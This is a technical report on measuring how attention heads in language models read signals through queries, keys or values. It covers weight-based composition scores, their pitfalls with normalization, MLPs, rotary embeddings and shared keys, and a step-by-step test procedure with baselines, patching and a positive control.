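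Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fix this in a version called ACC++:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Split the residual-stream vector at one of these positions into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction of W_QK. Every combination is a candidate signal.
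4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, after the softmax. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average circuit from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

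The same heads can also exchange different signals on different prompts, which a single score for each pair of heads can't show. In GPT-2 small, the signals in the IOI circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M they depended more on the wording. Franco and colleagues repeated the task in four languages and found that models reused many components, but often with language-specific signals.

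The method assumes that a head's singular vectors line up with the features it responds to. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested this in a toy model whose features are known. When the head needed only one pair of features, its strongest singular vectors lined up with them. The paper proved that this alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. With several pairs, alignment requires the features to be nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other. A head that responds to more features than it has dimensions can't have a separate singular vector for each.

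Attention-causal communication also traces only signals that enter through queries and keys. It can help identify which of the two a signal uses, but it can't show whether values matter more.

### Normalization changes the composition score

Before each head, GPT-2 normalizes the residual-stream vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation, multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor and adding a learned offset. Folding the learned factors into the weights that follow doesn't change the model's output. To do this, replace W_Q with W_Q D, where D is a diagonal matrix of the factors, and do the same for W_K and W_V.

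Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed their lists of the 20 highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small after folding the factors and removing the mean from the weights. The table shows how many of the original pairs remained.

| | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Composition score | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Whether weights are folded can depend on the software version. TransformerLens, a widely used library, folded them by default in mid-2025, but version 4, from September 2026, no longer does. Two analyses of the same model can therefore start from different weights.

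The folded weights are the right ones for measuring a connection because they include D, layer norm's learned scale. Apart from layer norm's subtraction of the mean and division by the standard deviation, head a's output reaches head b's query through W_Q^b D W_O^a. A score computed from the original weights leaves out D, so it is based on W_Q^b W_O^a, a product that the model never computes.

Folding can change the projection kernel too, because D can tilt a head's read subspace. For example, a head that reads the direction (1, 1) has a squared cosine of 0.5 with the first coordinate. If the learned factors in D are 3 and 1, the head reads (3, 1) instead, and the squared cosine rises to 0.9. The kernel probably changed so little in GPT-2 small because a few unusually large or small factors can alter the dominant singular values a lot while barely tilting a 64-dimensional subspace.

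Folding is one example of a change to the weights that affects some scores but not others.

| Change to the weights | Composition score | Simpler composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a whole matrix by a constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescale query coordinates and undo it in the keys | Same | Changes | Same |
| Rotate the residual stream | Same | Same | Same |
| Fold in normalization | Changes | Changes | Changes, but little in GPT-2 small |
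| Stretch the residual stream in some directions | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The last change is an invertible change of basis that is not a rotation. In a model without normalization, you can stretch the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without affecting the output. All three scores then depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Normalization mostly removes this freedom because it divides by a measure of the vector's length, which stretching changes. The objection is therefore weaker for real language models than for simplified models without normalization.

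The eigenvalue tests that Elhage and colleagues used for induction heads don't have this problem. They multiply all the weights along a path that starts and ends with tokens, so any change of basis cancels out.

### MLPs can carry or cancel the signal

The product of two heads' weights includes only the direct route between them. Suppose an earlier head writes direction e1, an MLP neuron responds to e1 by writing e2, and a later head reads only e2. Every overlap score for the two heads is 0, even though the later head depends on the earlier one. An MLP could also respond to e1 by writing −e1, which would cancel the signal before it reached a later head that reads e1. The overlap could then be perfect but have no effect.

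More layers between two heads mean more of these indirect routes. A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small and a head in layer 9 have five MLP layers between them, each with 3,072 neurons.

Yamagiwa and colleagues note that their scan misses some known IOI links even when they include the 30 highest-scoring pairs for each side. For example, the outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads overlap little with the keys of the inhibition heads. MLPs, which the scan leaves out, are a possible explanation. The path patching that established the IOI circuit fixed the outputs of other heads but let the MLPs respond, so a link it found can run partly through MLPs.

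One remedy is to include routes through MLP neurons in the scan, as Wang did. This finds many possible routes but doesn't show which neurons are active. The derivatives that Sun and colleagues calculated account for which neurons are active, but only for particular prompts.

### Rotary embeddings make a match depend on distance

In models that rotate queries and keys by position, the unscaled score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K x_j, where R_Δ is a rotation determined by their distance, Δ = i − j. R_Δ rotates coordinates in pairs, and some pairs rotate much faster with distance than others.

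Suppose a head's query and key are the same two-dimensional vector of length 1, and the rotation is one radian per token. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. The unrotated product, W_QᵀW_K, indicates a perfect match, but at a distance of three tokens the score is close to its minimum of −1. If the rotation were only 0.001 radians per token, the score would still be 0.995 at a distance of 100.

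Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how strongly a head's weights respond to this rotation:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R_Δ − I)W_K‖_F² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖_F².

The average uses distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts. If ρ is 0, the head's scores don't depend on position at any of those distances. Induction heads need to match tokens wherever they occur, so their ρ should be low. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head attended like an induction head on repeated random tokens.

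| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

This result is useful, given that computing ρ requires no input text. Bento describes low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, though a correlation can't establish that it is necessary. ρ describes one head at a time, so it can't identify the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. It measures what a head can do, so a head with high ρ may still ignore position on a particular input.

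Bento also tested a practical use in Mistral-7B, with a method that rescales positions so that a model can handle longer texts. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.6 to 19.4 on short texts when the method changed all heads, but only to 12.9 when it changed the half with the highest ρ. Bento did not compare this with changing a random half, and changing fewer heads would probably do less damage whichever heads were chosen.

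For links between heads, the simplest approach is to compute the full query and key scores at several distances. The rotation doesn't affect the projection kernel, which also means the kernel can't show whether a signal that reaches the keys will raise or lower attention at a given distance. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead, which leaves a single W_QK for each head.

### Shared keys and values produce ties

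To save memory, many models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own query weights but share key and value weights. Qwen2-0.5B has 14 heads per layer but only two sets of key and value weights, each shared by seven heads. An earlier head therefore has the same projection kernel score with the keys of all seven heads that share a set. The 20 highest-scoring pairs for keys might involve only three sets of key weights.

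Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2-0.5B out of their search for hub heads because of these ties. The ties also complicate significance tests, since seven identical scores count as only one piece of evidence. It is better to score each shared key or value matrix once. Comparing these scores with query scores still takes care, because the highest of seven query scores will tend to exceed a single key score by chance.

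The full composition score differs across the seven heads even though they share a key matrix, because it multiplies that matrix by each head's own query matrix. These differences come from the queries, and all seven heads still read the same key subspace.

Some newer models use multi-query attention, in which all heads in a layer share one set of key and value weights. Others use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the residual stream into a smaller vector and computes the keys and values from it.

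### Is a head the right unit?

All these scores rest on the assumption that each head has its own job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests an alternative that ignores the boundaries between heads. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. The parts are trained so that only a few matter on any input and the model still works when the others are removed, even in the most damaging combinations.

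Most of the query and key parts in the layer studied were spread across all six heads. One head looked like an ordinary previous-token head, directing about 60 percent of its attention to the preceding token. But the query part and the key part responsible for this behavior also directed attention toward recent tokens in other heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no noticeable effect.

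The same query part also worked with a different key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks. So the "previous-token head" had at least two functions, and it shared both with other heads. An overlap score for that head mixes these functions, and a search for a single previous-token head would miss the parts of the mechanism in other heads.

The heads could be redundant copies of each other, or each could move different information. To find out, the study compared what their OV matrices read and write. It used the data-weighted similarity described earlier. Without the weighting, the expected similarity of two random heads is approximately

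d_head / (d + d_head + 1) = 128 / 897 = 0.143,

and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. This is slightly below the 128/768 = 0.167 that one would expect if every direction had equal strength, because random matrices have unequal singular values.

There is no simple formula for the weighted version, so the study applied the same weighting to random matrices as a baseline. Weighting by data makes all heads look more alike. In the extreme case, where the activations vary in only one direction, any two heads that read it have a similarity of 1. The directions that the heads read were no more similar than the random baseline. The heads therefore seem to share a rule for where to attend but mostly move different information, although the differences from chance were small.

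The 2026 paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows that heads can share work even when the jobs are completely separate. Transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent processes tracked those processes in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Sometimes each head handled one process, but sometimes a head contributed to several.

To see why both arrangements can work, suppose subspace F needs an average of two earlier positions with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and subspace G needs weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

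| | Head 1 attends | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 0.6, 0.4 | F only | 0.2, 0.8 | G only |
| Shared jobs | 1, 0 | 0.6 to F, 0.2 to G | 0, 1 | 0.4 to F, 0.8 to G |

Both arrangements add the same vectors to the residual stream. In the second, neither head's attention pattern matches either job, and a later head that reads only F overlaps with both earlier heads. The paper addresses this with "effective subspace attention", which combines attention patterns with what the OV matrices write to a chosen subspace. In the example, summing the two heads' contributions to F recovers the weights 0.6 and 0.4 under both arrangements.

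### Which errors favor queries, keys or values?

Unused connections, indirect routes through MLPs and tasks spread over several heads can affect scores on the query, key or value side. Without evidence that they affect one side more than the others, it is reasonable to treat them mainly as noise. Routes through MLPs are a partial exception, because the links that a scan of head pairs misses in the year-completion circuit are on the value side.

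Folding the learned normalization factors into the weights changed composition scores involving queries or keys more than those involving only values and outputs, even though the same factors apply to queries, keys and values. After folding, many pairs appeared in the top 20 for both queries and keys, so part of the apparent difference between the two came from using unfolded weights. Any comparison based on composition scores should use folded weights.

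Rotary embeddings affect only queries and keys, while grouped-query attention makes heads share key and value matrices but not query matrices. Neither necessarily makes weight scores work better for one type of matrix than another. In Qwen2-0.5B, for example, the projection kernel identified IOI heads best from key matrices and worst from value matrices, although heads share both in the same way.

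Equal overlap scores for queries, keys and values don't imply equal effects, because only queries and keys act through the softmax. A signal that reaches the queries or keys has no effect if it raises every attention score equally. Values have no such cancellation, because the head passes on whatever it reads from the positions it attends to. Overlap can therefore overstate the influence of queries and keys, but it can also understate it, since a small change in the scores may redirect a head completely when two positions are nearly tied.

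Counting links is also risky because many heads share the same directions. In the layer that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examined, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, compared with 226 value parts. If larger models have a similar structure, weight scans could be counting the same few signals several times, which would explain some of the excess of query links over value links.

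## How would one run the test on a given model?

Anyone with a small open model can test whether its later heads read a particular signal mainly through their queries, keys or values. The procedure here combines published methods. None of the studies described so far ran all of its steps together, so it makes sense to try it first on a model where the answer is known, such as the two-layer model at the end of this section.

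### Choose the source and the later heads

Before computing any scores, one should state a hypothesis that specifies a source and a set of later heads. The source can be a head's write subspace or the subspace of a known feature. For example, the hypothesis might be that the ten heads that attend to list items read the item's place in the list more through their keys than through their values. One should choose the later heads by their behavior on prompts, because choosing them by their weights would make the test circular.

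Naming a few heads in advance also greatly reduces the number of random draws needed. Ten heads with three sides each give 30 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/30, or 0.0017. A p-value can get that low with 599 draws, whereas a scan of every link in GPT-2 small needs about 570,000.

### Prepare the weights

The scores should use weights with the learned normalization factors folded in. In TransformerLens, the older loader, HookedTransformer, folds them in by default. The current loader, TransformerBridge, does so only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The code below assumes version 3, which has both loaders, because Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, planned to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version.

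TransformerLens places weight matrices to the right of the vectors they multiply, so its matrices are transposed relative to the equations in this report. This matters most for the full composition score, because transposing W_QK swaps the query score with the key score, and one misplaced transpose would reverse the conclusion.

Read fractions also depend on how W_QK and W_OV are each split into two factors, which is partly arbitrary. The `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` option, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, divides each product evenly between its two factors. It is off by default and doesn't suit models with rotary embeddings. If turning it on changes the result, the original result depended partly on how the weights happened to be stored.

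### Compute the scores and two baselines

The pseudocode computes the read fraction for each side of each later head and compares it with both baselines. U is an orthonormal basis of the source's k-dimensional subspace.

```
W = {"Q": model.W_Q, "K": model.W_K, "V": model.W_V}
# each has shape [layer, head, d, d_head]

def read_fraction(U, M):
    return norm(U.T @ M)**2 / norm(M)**2

baselines = {
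    "random":     [orthonormalize(randn(d, k)) for _ in range(10000)],
    "same model": control_subspaces,     # also d × k
}

for layer, head in later_heads:
    for side in ["Q", "K", "V"]:
        M = W[side][layer, head]
        observed = read_fraction(U, M)
        for name, draws in baselines.items():
            null = [read_fraction(R, M) for R in draws]
            ratio = observed / mean(null)
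            p = (1 + count(null >= observed)) / (1 + len(null))
            save(layer, head, side, name, ratio, p)
```

The random baseline should average k/d, which is a quick check on the code. How many draws are needed depends on their purpose. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* averaged 100 random draws for its principal angles, which is plenty for an average but can't produce a p-value below 0.0099.

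The same-model baseline needs control subspaces that resemble the source. For a feature, these can be other features of the same dimension, found by the same method, or random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the activations. For a head, they are the write subspaces of other heads in its layer. In GPT-2 small, each head has only 11 such controls, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, and reporting a percentile is better than claiming significance.

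*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) shows why one baseline isn't enough. It measured how strongly attention keys concentrate in a few dimensions, using activations instead of weights. The concentration exceeded both a Gaussian baseline and a shuffled one in all nine models. But in Pythia 160M, shuffling reproduced 0.819 of the apparent effect of 0.885, so the concentration came mostly from the distributions of individual key coordinates, not from learned structure across tokens.

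Mechanistic Validity's published tool *B04 — Weight Alignment* also uses a baseline from the same model. It compares the alignment among a circuit's heads with that among random sets of heads, and treats a score more than two standard deviations above average as unlikely to be chance. That threshold is too low for 30 tests. The tool also compares only each head's strongest direction, so it would miss signals like the one in the inhibition heads.

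Two practical details can distort the results if the reader uses composition scores or the projection kernel instead:

- The TransformerLens function `all_composition_scores` returns zero for pairs in which the supposed later head isn't actually later. In GPT-2 small, these zeros make up 54 percent of the entries. If they stay in the baseline, an average pair appears to be at the 77th percentile.
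- For their diagram of the two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues set below-chance scores to zero and divided by the maximum. That makes a diagram easier to read, but a test should keep the original values, because many value links in trained models score below chance.

### Compare the three sides within each head

The key and value scores need a direct comparison, because one can be significant and the other not without a significant difference between them. For each head, one divides the key ratio by the value ratio, then does the same for every control subspace. The p-value is the share of controls whose result is at least as large as the tested subspace's, with 1 added to both counts as before.

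The same approach works for the whole set of heads. If keys lead in all ten, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.002, but it assumes that the heads are independent. Heads often read the same directions, and in models with grouped-query attention some share the same keys. To account for this dependence, one can count how many of the ten heads have keys in the lead for each control subspace.

### A hypothetical result

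Suppose a model has d = 768 and a four-dimensional subspace encodes an item's place in a list. The read fraction expected by chance is 4/768, or 0.0052. The other numbers in this example are invented and describe one later head.

| | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read fraction | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| Ratio to random subspaces | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

The key weights have six times as much of their squared norm in this subspace as expected by chance. This is unlikely to be luck, since fewer than one random subspace in 10,000 would score as high even if the keys read only one direction. The value ratio is less certain. About 6 percent of random subspaces would match it if the values read only one direction, but fewer than one in 10,000 would if they read eight equally. The query ratio is close to chance.

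So the feature could affect how strongly this head attends to an item, and it may also be part of what the head copies. The ratios don't show whether the head uses the feature on real prompts, or whether the feature raises or lowers attention. They also don't measure effects on the output, so they don't show that the keys are 2.6 times as important as the values.

The keys may also depend on the feature much more than 3.1 percent suggests. If activations have ten times as much variance along each of the feature's four directions as along any other, and vary independently in each direction, the feature accounts for 24 percent of the variance in the head's keys, 11 percent in its values and 6 percent in its queries.

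Suppose the same-model baseline consists of 200 other four-dimensional features, with typical ratios of 1 for queries, 5 for keys and 1 for values.

| | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to random subspaces | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Typical ratio for other features | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Ratio to other features | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The score for the keys is now unremarkable. If 60 of the 200 features score at least 6.0, its p-value is 61/201, or 0.30. This head's keys read most features strongly, so the score is little evidence of anything specific to this feature. The score for the values now stands out most, but whether 2.3 is unusual depends on how widely the other features' value scores vary.

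The second baseline removes the evidence that the link is special, but the link is still there, so the head could still use the feature to direct its attention.

### What each outcome suggests

"High" in this table means high compared with both baselines.

| Outcome | Reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Keys or queries high | The signal could change where these heads attend | Patch that input and see whether attention moves |
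| Values high | These heads could copy the signal onward | Patch the value input, then test which later heads read the copy and through which side |
| All three high | The heads may use the signal in several ways, or read a subspace that most heads read | Score heads outside the chosen set, then patch each input separately |
| None high | There may be no direct link, or it may use one narrow direction or pass through an MLP | Score single directions, then patch the source and let the MLPs respond |

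A high value score doesn't rule out a role in routing, as the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit show.

### Confirm the result by patching

The patching test needs pairs of prompts that differ in the feature but are otherwise as similar as possible. Let x₁ and x₂ be the residual-stream vectors that enter the later head at the same position in runs 1 and 2. The patch replaces x₂ with

x₂ + UUᵀ(x₁ − x₂),

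which changes only the part of the vector inside the feature's subspace. Three separate runs apply this change to the input of the head's queries, keys and values. The query patch applies at the position from which the head attends, and the other two apply at the positions it might attend to.

For each run, one should record the head's attention and the model's answer. A query or key patch can affect the head's attention but not its values, while a value patch does the reverse. Patching queries or keys is also more specific than a pattern-only patch, which restores a change in attention regardless of its cause. If the key patch changes both the attention and the answer, and control subspaces patched the same way do not, the key-side interpretation has causal support.

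TransformerLens has separate intervention points for the query, key and value inputs, called `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that in the older loader, they work only when `use_split_qkv_input` is turned on. They act on the residual stream before normalization, so the model then normalizes the patched vector. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, they aren't available for models with multi-head latent attention, such as DeepSeek V3.

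If patching one head has no effect, other heads may be compensating, so the next step is to patch the whole chosen set together. Removing the set is a useful additional test of whether the heads matter for the task at all. Xu compares each such ablation with two others:

- **Random heads:** the same number of other heads from each of the same layers. Xu recommends at least five random selections when their effect is large or surprising.
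- **All heads in those layers:** an upper limit on the damage. If a few chosen heads do nearly as much damage as all of them, those heads account for most of what the layers contribute to the task.

### A positive control

The best-known result this procedure should reproduce is the link from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys. TransformerLens can load a suitable two-layer attention-only model with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")`. Yamagiwa and colleagues used this model, which has eight heads per layer. The public weights are listed as Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*. Judging by that name, the model has a width of 512, so each head has 64 dimensions.

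The chance values differ from those in GPT-2 small. The expected projection kernel is 64²/512 = 8, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected read fraction for a write subspace is 64/512 = 0.125, and the expected composition score is about 0.044.

The control has four steps:

1. Run the model on random tokens repeated once. In the first layer, find the two heads that attend most to the previous token. In the second, find the two that attend most to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.
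2. Compute the projection kernel between each first-layer head's output weights and each second-layer head's query, key and value weights. This gives 64 pairs for each side.
3. Check that the two previous-token heads have the highest key scores with the stronger induction head. In a random ranking, those two pairs would take the top two places only once in 2,016 times.
4. Subtract each previous-token head's output from the stronger induction head's query, key and value inputs in turn, then subtract both together. Removing it from the keys should reduce attention to the right token far more than removing it from the queries, and removing it from the values can't change that attention at all.

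Ranking heads by average attention is safer than copying Xu's thresholds in step 1. Xu requires attention to the target to be at least 50 times a uniform baseline for induction heads and 100 times for previous-token heads. With 256 tokens, that ratio can't exceed 255, but Xu reports values above a million for some heads. The code therefore probably uses a different baseline from the paper's.

Low key scores for the weaker induction head should not count as a failure, since Yamagiwa and colleagues also found low key scores for it. The composition score missed one of the two expected pairs, so it is a poor choice for this control. TransformerLens computes composition scores, but the user has to add the projection kernel. Yamagiwa and colleagues have released code for it.

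A model with random weights provides the opposite check. TransformerBridge can build a small one with `boot_native`. The model's ratios to the random baseline should be close to 1 for queries, keys and values. If one side is consistently higher, the code probably has an error.
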